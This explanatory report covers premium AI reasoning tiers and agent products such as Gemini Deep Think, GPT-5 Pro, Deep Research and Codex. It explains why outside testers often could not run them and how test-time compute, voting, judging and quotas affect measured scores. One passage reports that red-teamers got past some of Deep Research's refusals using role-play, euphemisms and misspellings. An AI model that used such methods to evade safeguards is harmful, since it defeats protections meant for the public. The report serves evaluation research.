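# Premium AI reasoning modes and agent products that outside testers could not run

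## What are premium tiers and agent products, and how do outside testers reach a model?

AI companies usually let any software developer rent the ordinary version of a model and pay by use. Their stronger offerings include premium tiers, which use more computation on each answer, and agent products, which give a model tools such as a web browser and let it work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini Deep Think are premium tiers, while OpenAI's Deep Research and Codex are agent products. Several of these reached paying subscribers of a chat app before independent testers could run them through pay-by-use access. A test score published under a model's name may therefore come from a weaker system than some users had.

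In August 2025 Google put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think into its Gemini chat app for subscribers to AI Ultra, its top plan. Subscribers selected Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched on "Deep Think" and could send a fixed number of prompts a day. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the model in this mode generates many ideas in parallel, revises or combines them, and can run code and search the web. Testers with a key to Google's programming interface could call the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Deep Think, for which Google promised only a trial with selected "trusted testers" in the coming weeks. A small group of mathematicians and academics received a slower, related model that reasons for hours and had reached gold-medal standard at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Three groups of outsiders therefore had access to different strengths of Gemini, and those who relied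 on the programming interface had the weakest. In December, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced the next version, which Google again released first to AI Ultra subscribers.

### What a score belongs to

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The companies discussed here keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers, and outsiders use those models through either an application programming interface (API) or an app. With an API, a program sends a request to the company's servers, which return the model's output, and the company charges by the amount of text. An app, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a finished product that a person uses by typing.

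Either way, the model runs inside software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it instructions and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and decides when to continue or stop. Through an API, testers can write most of the harness themselves, while an app comes with one the company has written. A test score reflects the whole configuration, which consists of the weights, reasoning setting, harness, tools and safeguards. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software problems. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on this test by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

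Dangerous capability tests measure skills that could enable severe harm, chiefly in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. In a typical cybersecurity test, called a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string. A biology test may ask what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on the safety tests of a model or product (Google calls it a model card). For example, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent product that people were using inside ChatGPT. Deep Research was the first system that OpenAI rated a medium risk in cybersecurity.

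### A test through the API

Most outside testing starts with automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, expects them to be among the first tests a new independent evaluator runs (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The American standards agency NIST recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

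Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), illustrates the routine. A test in Inspect has a dataset of questions, a "solver" that obtains the answers, and a "scorer" that grades them, as UK AISI's *Tutorial* explains. The tester types one command that names the test and the model. The script then sends the questions, often hundreds and many at a time, and logs each reply. If a large run is interrupted, the same command resumes it. The scorer checks multiple-choice answers against a key, and a second model can grade free-form answers. One script can also run every test on every model in a list. Epoch AI runs its in-house evaluations on Inspect, with the same documented settings across models.

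Through an API, the tester sets the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output, the tools and the length limits. Often the tester can fix the version too. OpenAI's API page for *o1-pro*, a premium tier that did reach the API, lists a dated "snapshot" that a customer can lock in so that behaviour stays the same. Some API models lack this option. When OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5-Codex on the API, it warned in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it would regularly update the underlying snapshot.

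Then the tester runs the whole test again, because the same model can answer differently each time. Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Evaluators usually run a benchmark like this 8 to 32 times and average the results.

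An API score is still an imperfect measurement. Epoch AI found that bugs and instability at the companies that host models cause more evaluation errors than anything else, especially with new models. Testers hold prompts and settings constant when they compare two models, but they have to adapt them to a model to find out the most it can do. Evaluators call this elicitation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a test without it can badly misjudge a model's ability. More computation per answer and a better harness are both forms of elicitation, so a developer that sells a premium tier or agent product is partly selling elicitation it has already done.

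### What a chat app prevents

Epoch AI had almost none of this when it tested Deep Think in 2025, because no API was available. Google commissioned the work, but Epoch kept editorial control. The main test was FrontierMath, Epoch's set of 350 math problems from advanced undergraduate to research level. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, four employees entered the problems into the Gemini app by hand over several days. For each problem, they saved the full reply and took a screenshot to show that Deep Think was switched on, and a colleague checked the screenshots. When the app returned nothing, they tried again up to ten times, but nine problems never produced a reply.

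Testers who have access only through the app may be unable to send prompts automatically. They could in principle write a script that operates the app, but the contract may forbid it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals, bar users from extracting output "automatically or programmatically" and from bypassing rate limits. Separate business terms cover the API.

Testers who can reach a model only through an app also lose control over its settings. Through an API, they can usually leave out the search tool. Deep Think came with search and code execution built in, and Epoch did not try to recreate its standard harness around the app. The problem was worse with Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's premium tier. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that the web version was so inclined to search that it often found published write-ups of the problems the tester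 wanted it to solve.

Repeating a test is hard when each run takes days of human work and the app limits prompts. Epoch recorded one reply per FrontierMath problem. It first tested GPT-5 Pro by hand in the web app, then on its usual harness once OpenAI had opened the API. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, on 48 of the hardest problems each run solved six, including two that the other missed. The matching totals are mildly reassuring about hand testing, though two runs of one model are limited evidence.

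Testers can still log and grade replies, but they have to do it by hand. Nineteen of Deep Think's replies did not follow the answer format that Epoch's grading software needed, so staff read them and counted the nine they judged correct. This raised the score on the easier tiers by about three points, to 29%, and the score on the hardest by two.

Mathematics is close to the easiest case for testing through a chat window, since a person can paste in a question and copy out an answer. But in UK AISI's example of a capture-the-flag test, the model works inside an isolated computer that the tester has prepared. It issues commands, reads the results and tries again, for up to thirty messages per challenge. Relaying all that by hand would be slow and error-prone, so the loss of the API most hinders some of the tests that matter most for safety.

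### Same weights, special weights, or a better harness

Some premium tiers run the same weights as the standard API model but add test-time compute, which is computation spent while answering rather than during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 Pro as the model gpt-5-thinking with a setting for "parallel test time compute". ChatGPT had that setting, while API customers got gpt-5-thinking itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* later described GPT-5.5 Pro the same way. An API tester in this position has the right weights and lacks only the setting. For that reason, OpenAI treated its safety results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not rerun the tests. But the extra computation could still change the scores, so its effect has to be measured.

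Deep Think fits this description only in part. Google wrote that it had also developed new reinforcement learning techniques (training by trial and reward) to encourage the model to use its longer reasoning paths. If only Deep Think received that training, an API customer who spent more computation on Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have been using a different model.

Other products explicitly use different weights, because the company trained a model for the job and at first offered it only inside the product. OpenAI launched Deep Research in ChatGPT in February 2025 with a version of o3, its next reasoning model, that it had trained on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. A single query could run for 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Outside testers had access to neither this version nor the ordinary o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. The original Codex,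 a programming agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT that May, ran on codex-1, a version of o3 trained on real coding tasks. Developers using the API got codex-mini-latest, a smaller model derived from o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). OpenAI published codex-1's standing instructions, so an outsider could have copied part of the harness, but running o3 in that copy would not have reproduced the effects of codex-1's additional training.

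Other agent products put an ordinary API model into the company's own harness. Codex CLI, an open-source program that runs in a developer's terminal, could use the standard o3 and o4-mini. In mid-2025 the name "Codex" could mean either a harness that anyone could download or a special model that outsiders could not call. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are similar tools, and an add-on to Inspect runs all three inside the tester's own isolated environment with whatever model the tester picks. The main obstacle to testing these products is effort, along with some loss of comparability. Epoch AI considers a plain standard harness good enough for ranking models, but thinks that measuring the frontier of ability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

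### Two ways to be wrong

How far, then, do results for standard API models understate what users can reach, and when does the error run the other way?

A test understates what AI can do when a stronger product exists and the tester has not run it. Even developers, who can run all their own products, may not measure everything those products can do. In its Deep Research card, OpenAI called its dangerous capability results a lower bound because further prompting, extra training, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more. Outsiders who have only the standard API model are testing a weaker system, so their results understate capability even more.

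A test overstates the performance available to the public when it measures a stronger configuration than any the public receives. Google's Olympiad gold came from the model that reasons for hours. In Google's internal test, the faster version in the app scored 61% on the same problems, a bronze-medal result, compared with 83% for the gold-medal models.

In dangerous capability tests, developers deliberately test versions of a model that differ from the launched product. OpenAI tested both the launched Deep Research model and a "pre-mitigation" model, which had different final training, lacked the added safety training and was never used in a product. A model with less training to refuse shows more of what it can do, and OpenAI wanted to measure the worst case it knew of. The pre-mitigation model's score therefore overstates what an ordinary subscriber could get from the launched product.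 The gap may be smaller for a determined subscriber, because outside specialists whom OpenAI asked to attack Deep Research got past some of its refusals with role-play, euphemisms and deliberate misspellings.

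## How does the same model become stronger in a premium tier?

A premium tier that runs on the same weights as the standard API model, as OpenAI has said GPT-5 Pro does, must get its extra strength from test-time compute. The model can reason longer in a single attempt, or it can make several attempts, which the system turns into one answer. Turning several attempts into one answer is the hardest part, because a model that has produced a correct answer among eight often cannot identify it.

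### One long attempt or many

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and a larger allowance of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce) leaves room for more of this. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, the working for a problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. API customers influence the amount through an "effort" setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max".

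Testers can already buy long reasoning through the API, but it does not always raise scores much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high effort on the three easier tiers of the FrontierMath test, a difference small enough to be chance.

An early mistake can also ruin a single line of reasoning, because later steps build on it. Parallel sampling runs the same model on the same question several times. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts diverge, and one may avoid the error that ruined the others. Eight attempts run side by side take only as long as the slowest one.

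*PRISM* (2026), a study of Deep Think-style systems, divides their process into creating a pool of candidate solutions, rewriting the candidates to improve them, and reducing the pool to one answer. Creating more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct one but doesn't help identify it.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

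pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluators use the same name for the share of tasks in a test that at least one of k attempts solves.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and the system makes k = 8 independent attempts, all eight fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. But a subscriber to a premium tier receives only one answer. If the system picked one of the eight at random, that answer would be right 20% of the time. If it used a judge that finds a right answer 60% of the time when the pool contains one, the success rate would be 0.83 × 0.6, or about 50%, which is two and a half times the rate for a single attempt but still far below 83%.

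An imperfect judge can cancel the gain from parallel attempts. In the math experiments of *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3-Next solved 31 of 60 problems when it answered directly. When it made parallel attempts, at least one was correct on 38 problems, but the model judged its own attempts and submitted a correct answer on only 30. It chose correctly on about four in five of those 38 problems, but the eight it got wrong outnumbered the seven that the parallel attempts had added.

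For some tasks, the user can check answers without a judge. For example, an attacker can test every candidate for a stolen password by trying to log in, so pass@k is close to what the attacker can achieve. Trying every candidate may be impractical or impossible for a legal analysis or a laboratory plan.

### Voting

Majority voting takes the least compute of the ways to choose among attempts. The system compares the final answers and returns the most common one. If three of ten attempts correctly arrive at 42 and the other seven give seven different answers, the system returns 42, although only 30% of the attempts were right.

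Now suppose that four of the seven wrong attempts make the same mistake and arrive at 36. The vote goes to 36, four to three. More attempts will not fix this if the shared error is more likely than the right answer. For example, if each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving the same wrong one, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three attempts and only 25% with eleven.

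On a test that mixes easy and hard problems, voting can therefore raise the score at first and later lower it. Accuracy on the easy problems soon levels off, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found such declines in 2024.

Models often get a problem right in only a minority of their attempts. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports how often a model succeeded in 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. It never solved three of the problems, and it solved another ten between 1 and 14 times. Pass@32 counts all ten as solved because at least one attempt was right. On four of the ten, the model was right at most three times, so a vote would choose a wrong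 answer if four or more attempts agreed on it.

Voting also requires answers that software can match, but two correct proofs or two correct programs may have almost no text in common.

### Judging

A judge model reads the candidates themselves. It can score each one alone, compare them in pairs as in a tournament, or assess the whole set together. Comparing candidates seems to work better than scoring each alone. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) found that a judge trained to process all candidates together gave more reliable confidence scores than judges that saw one at a time. *V1* (2026) tested pairwise comparison on programming problems, using 16 candidates from OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 40.2% with a single attempt to 63.9%. There was almost no room for improvement on the easy problems, since a single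 attempt already solved 99.3% of them.

Giving the judge more compute helps only up to a point. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested the method from *V1* with increasing compute budgets, and accuracy levelled off for every pool size. On HMMT 2025, a harder contest for school students, the answers the model selected were still much worse than the best available in the same pool.

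An automatic check also limits accuracy if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, the check passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and the system keeps sampling until an answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are right is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. Further sampling cannot raise this share, because it does not depend on the number of attempts. On a harder problem, where each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, only 17% of accepted answers are right.

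### Merging and rewriting

A system can also have a model read several candidate answers and write a new one. Of the three methods, only this one can produce an answer that none of the candidates contained, for example by joining the first half of one proof to the second half of another. The model can also write a confident justification for a mistake that most of the candidates share.

*PRISM* compared these methods by starting each from the same ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b. Methods that rewrite candidates did so for five rounds. The tests were two 2025 school contests (AIME and HMMT) and 120 questions from GPQA Diamond, the science test. In "debate", the model revises each candidate in light of the others. "Repeated merging" combines small groups of candidates into new ones in each round. The scores are averages over three runs, and the costs are estimated totals for all three tests.

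| Method | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.9% | 44.4% | 59.7% | $0.08 |
| Majority vote of ten | 76.7% | 58.9% | 65.8% | $0.87 |
| Debate, then a vote | 85.6% | 72.2% | 65.0% | $4.67 |
| Debate, then a merged answer | 82.2% | 75.6% | 58.1% | $4.80 |
| Repeated merging, then a vote | 87.8% | 77.8% | 68.6% | $4.03 |
| Repeated merging, then a merged answer | 84.4% | 74.4% | 64.7% | $4.15 |
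| PRISM's own method | 90.0% | 75.4% | 71.4% | $6.76 |
| One attempt by the larger gpt-oss-120b | 77.8% | 68.9% | 69.7% | $0.20 |

Plain voting achieved more than half of the best gain on AIME and about half on GPQA, at roughly an eighth of the cost of the most expensive method. Rewriting helped a lot on AIME but much less on GPQA, where debate followed by a merged answer did slightly worse than a single attempt. Many of the methods scored within a few points of each other, and scores varied by up to several points between runs, so the exact order of the leading methods means little.

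In the last row, the small model overtook one with about six times as many parameters when given enough extra computation, but at about thirty times the larger model's cost.

### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Google describes Deep Think as generating ideas in parallel and then combining them, which amounts to parallel sampling with some form of merging. Google has not disclosed how many attempts Deep Think makes, how it chooses among them or how much more computation it uses than the standard model. For the 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* states that the mode is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro but does not describe the method.

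Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google also gave the system that won Olympiad gold additional training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. Its score of 35 out of 42 therefore does not show how much parallel thinking alone adds.

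OpenAI's account has changed over time. Its API page *o3-pro* says only that the model uses more compute "to think harder", at ten times o3's price per token. For GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI said that the extra computation ran in parallel. With GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, "pro" became a mode that API customers can switch on separately from the effort setting. *Using GPT-5.6* says that this mode applies "more model work" and returns a single final answer, and that customers don't need to ask for several candidates.

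The Pro settings probably generate several candidate answers and then choose one or merge them, since OpenAI has described the computation as parallel and the user sees one answer. Outsiders can only guess whether the system uses voting, a judge or merging, and how many candidates it generates. The tenfold price of o3-pro might suggest about ten, but a price also reflects what customers will pay.

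Testers can better estimate how much more computation pro mode uses with newer models. OpenAI adds up the tokens from all the work in pro mode and bills them at the model's standard rates, so a tester can run the same tasks with and without pro mode and compare the billed tokens. This comparison doesn't show how pro mode used the extra computation.

### Why the gains flatten

The pass@k formula applies to each problem separately, because each has its own p. Using a test's average score as p gives the wrong result when the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average score is 20%, as in the earlier example. Eight attempts will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass@8 is 49%, whereas the formula with p = 0.2 gives 83%.

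Attempts by the same model are not independent, because they share its knowledge and blind spots. If one attempt at a problem fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Early attempts solve the easier problems, and later ones mostly repeat earlier results.

Allowing more attempts raised scores on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out the logic of a program without its source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96% within four. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, which leaves few tasks that it could not solve.

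In October 2025, Epoch AI extended the curve much further with 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. Epoch gave the model ten times the usual token budget to avoid cutting long attempts short. Answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are unlikely even over many tries. The right-hand column below applies the formula as if every problem had p = 0.29.

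| Runs | Solved at least once | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99% |

Doubling the number of runs on FrontierMath added 5.4 percentage points the first time but only 1.5 the last, with the gain shrinking by about one point at each doubling. Earlier work had suggested that each doubling adds about the same amount, in which case enough runs would eventually solve every problem. Epoch put the likely ceiling below 50%, though it could not rule out very slow growth that never stops. A bug also set the model to medium effort instead of high, which may have lowered the ceiling by a few points.

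As a check, Epoch picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. This does not prove that the model can't solve them. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

Epoch then pooled these runs with 95 others by various models and products. Together, the runs solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch guessed that repeating them all indefinitely would solve less than 70%. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model or product did. A single run of Deep Think solved two such problems, and 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14. Repeating the standard model is therefore a poor substitute for running a different product.

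If a premium tier only selects among k attempts by the standard model, it cannot score higher than that model's pass@k. A tester who knew k could measure this limit through the API without access to the premium tier. This limit does not hold if the tier also merges or rewrites solutions, or if it has had its own training.

These ceilings apply to 2025 models. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which is harder than the tiers Epoch used for this study.

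### Small gains over many steps

A modest improvement on a test of single questions can become a larger one on a long task. If a task has five steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. At 90% per step, the probability is 59%. Over ten steps, the same improvement raises the probability from 11% to 35%.

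The calculation assumes that steps succeed independently and that the model never corrects a mistake. Models that can see the result of an action sometimes notice an error and correct it, so they may complete real tasks more often than the calculation predicts.

The gain also depends on where the system uses its extra attempts. If it can reliably check each of the five steps and retry a failed one once, a step that succeeds 80% of the time on a single attempt will succeed 96% of the time, and the whole task will succeed 82% of the time. If it instead makes two complete attempts at the task and a perfect judge chooses between them, the success rate is only 55%.

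*PRISM* builds on step-by-step checking, though its checker is far from perfect. The same small model, given different instructions, scores each step of a solution, and the method uses those scores to choose which candidates to copy, rewrite or discard. Using the scores only to weight the final vote made little difference. Accuracy on AIME was 77.8%, against 76.7% for a plain vote, and accuracy on GPQA was slightly lower than with a plain vote. Gains were larger when the method also used the scores to guide the rewriting, but this took much more computation.

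### Which tasks benefit

Extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves some of the time and whose answers are easy to check. They bring little or no gain when the model already succeeds nearly every time or never produces a correct answer to select. Models often solve contest mathematics and short programming problems only some of the time, which is one reason premium tiers can look so strong on them.

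Longer tasks with tools have given weaker results. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* included 30 command-line tasks. One model solved three of them with a single attempt and three with parallel attempts, though not the same three. Qwen3-Next and another Chinese model, GLM-5, solved none with either method. On a separate set of 160 workflow tasks, some stage of the procedure failed on more than 110 tasks with gpt-oss and on 159 with the model MiniMax. Some of this reflects the particular procedure, and a company that tunes a product around its own model may avoid much of it.

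*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found more potential gain from repeated attempts, but the same difficulty in selecting a successful one. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 16 attempts at coding and tool-use tasks. The share of tasks with at least one success kept rising, but neither voting nor judging picked successful attempts often enough to match it, even with GPT-5 as an outside judge. Voting did best with small pools of attempts and then began to level off, while comparing attempts in pairs started lower and improved faster as the pools grew.

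When a problem has no answer key or automatic test, the result depends on how well a model can check reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this skill by having models look for faulty steps in written solutions to open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics. Longer thinking raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 61 to 75 out of 100. The smaller gpt-oss-20b barely improved when many quick judgments were combined, but improved a lot when it made one slow judgment. A premium tier for such problems may therefore need to use much of its computation for careful checking and less for producing more candidate solutions.

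Companies sell premium tiers for work that has no answer key. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which announced an upgrade in February 2026, presents the mode as a tool for research problems that often lack a single correct solution. There is some evidence that the extra computation helps with such work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), outside experts preferred GPT-5 Pro to the standard reasoning model on 67.8% of more than 1,000 practical prompts. But a preference is weaker evidence than a checked answer, particularly when a flaw would take hours to find. OpenAI recommends pro mode for difficult work such as "deep analysis with clear evaluation criteria", and standard mode when a customer's own tests show no meaningful gain from pro mode.

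## Which products could subscribers use but testers could not run, and for how long?

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers o1-pro, a version of its early reasoning model o1 that uses more computation per answer. Developers could not call it through the API until 19 March 2025, about fifteen weeks later. The delay has varied for other products. There was none for o3-pro, while Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think have never been available through an API.

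The table lists the main cases in order of release. Plan prices are monthly US prices at launch. API prices are per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Configuration | Release to subscribers | Plan price and quota | General API release | API price | App-only period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | 5 Dec 2024 | $200, no message cap | 19 Mar 2025 | $150 / $600 | 104 days |
| Deep Research | 2 Feb 2025 | $200, 100 queries a month | 26 June 2025 | $10 / $40 | 144 days |
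| Codex with codex-1 | 16 May 2025 | $200, or a business plan | None | – | Never ended |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | $200 | 10 June 2025 | $20 / $80 | None |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 9 July 2025 | $300 | None | – | Never ended |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 Aug 2025 | $250, fixed number of prompts a day | None | – | Never ended |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Aug 2025 | $200 | 6 Oct 2025 | $15 / $120 | 60 days |
| GPT-5-Codex | 15 Sept 2025 | Paid plans | 23 Sept 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | 8 days |
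| GPT-5.1 Pro | 19 Nov 2025 | $200 | None | – | Never ended |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | Paid plans | 4 Dec 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 Dec 2025 | $250, fixed number of prompts a day | By application from 12 Feb 2026 | – | At least 70 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | $200 | 11 Dec 2025 | $21 / $168 | None |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 Dec 2025 | Paid plans | 14 Jan 2026 | $1.75 / $14 | 27 days |
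| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | Paid plans | 24 Feb 2026 | $1.75 / $14 | 19 days |

OpenAI has shortened the wait for API access to its premium models, though not steadily. It released o3-pro in ChatGPT and the API on the same day, but kept GPT-5 Pro exclusive to ChatGPT for two months. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5.1 Pro replaced GPT-5 Pro for subscribers in November 2025. API testers had only GPT-5 Pro until GPT-5.2 Pro arrived three weeks later. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54 on ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on the API on launch day.

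Of the delays that ended, Deep Research's was the longest. When it ended, developers received the specially trained model but not the full product. In ChatGPT, a second model asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request before the research begins. Developers had to build that step themselves or do without it.

Products that stayed app-only can usually no longer be tested. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with its successor after four months, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5 Pro from ChatGPT 90 days after GPT-5.1 Pro came out. API releases can also be withdrawn. OpenAI now marks o3-pro and the dated version of o1-pro as deprecated, which normally means it intends to withdraw them. Researchers who want to know what the best-equipped subscribers could do in late 2025 now have to rely largely on what people recorded at the time.

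### Codex and the cybersecurity rating

OpenAI kept codex-1 off the API but released the later Codex models there, after delays of between one and four weeks.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, one level below the top of its risk scale. Subscribers got the model on 5 February 2026, with API access to follow, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3 Codex for software tasks on paid plans* (2026). It reached the API on 24 February, so for 19 days paying customers could use a model that outsiders could not run in an ordinary API test.

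Testers with a subscription could still automate GPT-5.3-Codex inside OpenAI's harness during those 19 days. The paid plans covered Codex's command-line program and code-editor extension as well as the app and website, and in October 2025 OpenAI had released a software kit that let other programs control Codex. Testers could not, however, put the model into a different harness to find out how much of a result came from the model itself. For a question such as what a subscriber can do with Codex, OpenAI's harness is the right one to test anyway.

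On 3 September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, first to selected organisations, and promised it to ChatGPT's paying users and API customers over the following days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rollout to subscribers "messy", according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Any head start that subscribers had over API customers was probably a matter of days.

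### Quotas and the time a test takes

When testers have to enter questions by hand, message limits decide how large a test can be.

GPT-6 Pro, the premium tier in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, is one such product. Notebookcheck reported that at launch, subscribers had 50 messages a week on the $100 plan and 200 a week on the $200 plan. OpenAI's Business Standard plan includes 15 Pro messages a month and Business Premium includes 50 a week, in both cases shared between GPT-6 Pro and the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. By October, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026), OpenAI had stopped publishing fixed message counts for its Pro plans.

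At those rates, putting each of FrontierMath's 350 problems to GPT-6 Pro once would take seven weeks on the $100 plan, just under two weeks on the $200 plan, and almost two years on Business Standard. Running GPQA-Diamond eight times would take 1,584 messages, or 32 weeks at the $100 plan's 50 messages a week. A tester who started when GPT-6 Astra came out would have finished about a third of those runs when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later.

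Paying more does not remove this limit. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, customers can buy credits for extra use of Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent product for longer jobs, but credits do not extend every model's allowance. Customer support cannot reset the limits either. Testers could get around them by splitting the job among several people, but each would need a separate subscription because OpenAI forbids sharing an account's login details.

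A tester who loses count of messages may also end up testing the wrong model. On the $200 plan, ChatGPT automatically switches to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort when the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance runs out, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Including answers from this older model at a lower setting in the final score would probably make GPT-6 Pro look weaker than it is.

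API limits are much higher than app quotas. For o1-pro, OpenAI's lowest paid tier allowed 500 requests and 30,000 tokens a minute. At about 10,000 tokens per answer, that is roughly three answers a minute, so one pass through GPQA-Diamond would take a little over an hour. App quotas are manageable for someone with a few hard questions a week, but they make measuring a model's accuracy very slow.

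### Price

Once a premium tier is on the API, price becomes the main obstacle to outside testing. o1-pro costs $600 per million output tokens, so a 10,000-token answer costs $6. Eight runs of GPQA-Diamond with answers of that length would cost about $9,500 on o1-pro and about $1,270 on o3-pro.

Agent tests can cost more, because the harness usually resends the task history to the model at every step. If a cybersecurity challenge takes thirty steps and the model reads an average of 20,000 tokens at each one, it reads 600,000 tokens in total, which would cost $90 with o1-pro, excluding output. Five attempts at each of fifty such challenges would cost $22,500 for input.

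A government institute or a large company can pay that for an important model, but a university group that wants to compare twenty models probably can't. High prices hinder testers much more than users, because a tester needs thousands of answers to estimate a success rate, while a user with one difficult problem needs one good answer, and $6 is not much to pay for it. High API prices can therefore keep a configuration out of published comparisons even though people with a serious use for it, harmful or otherwise, can still afford it.

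Prices have since fallen considerably. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output. At that rate, input for the thirty-step challenge would cost $4.80, or less with the discount for repeated text. Eight runs of GPQA-Diamond would cost about $630 in standard mode, or about $3,200 in pro mode if it used five times as many tokens.

### Long waits and different interfaces

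Premium tiers are slow, and testing software is often built for quick replies. OpenAI warns that some o3-pro requests take several minutes and may time out. The model cannot send its answer piece by piece, so the connection stays silent until the answer is finished, and the customer's software or something on the network may close it before then. To avoid this, OpenAI offers background mode, in which the tester's program submits the question, disconnects and checks back later for the answer.

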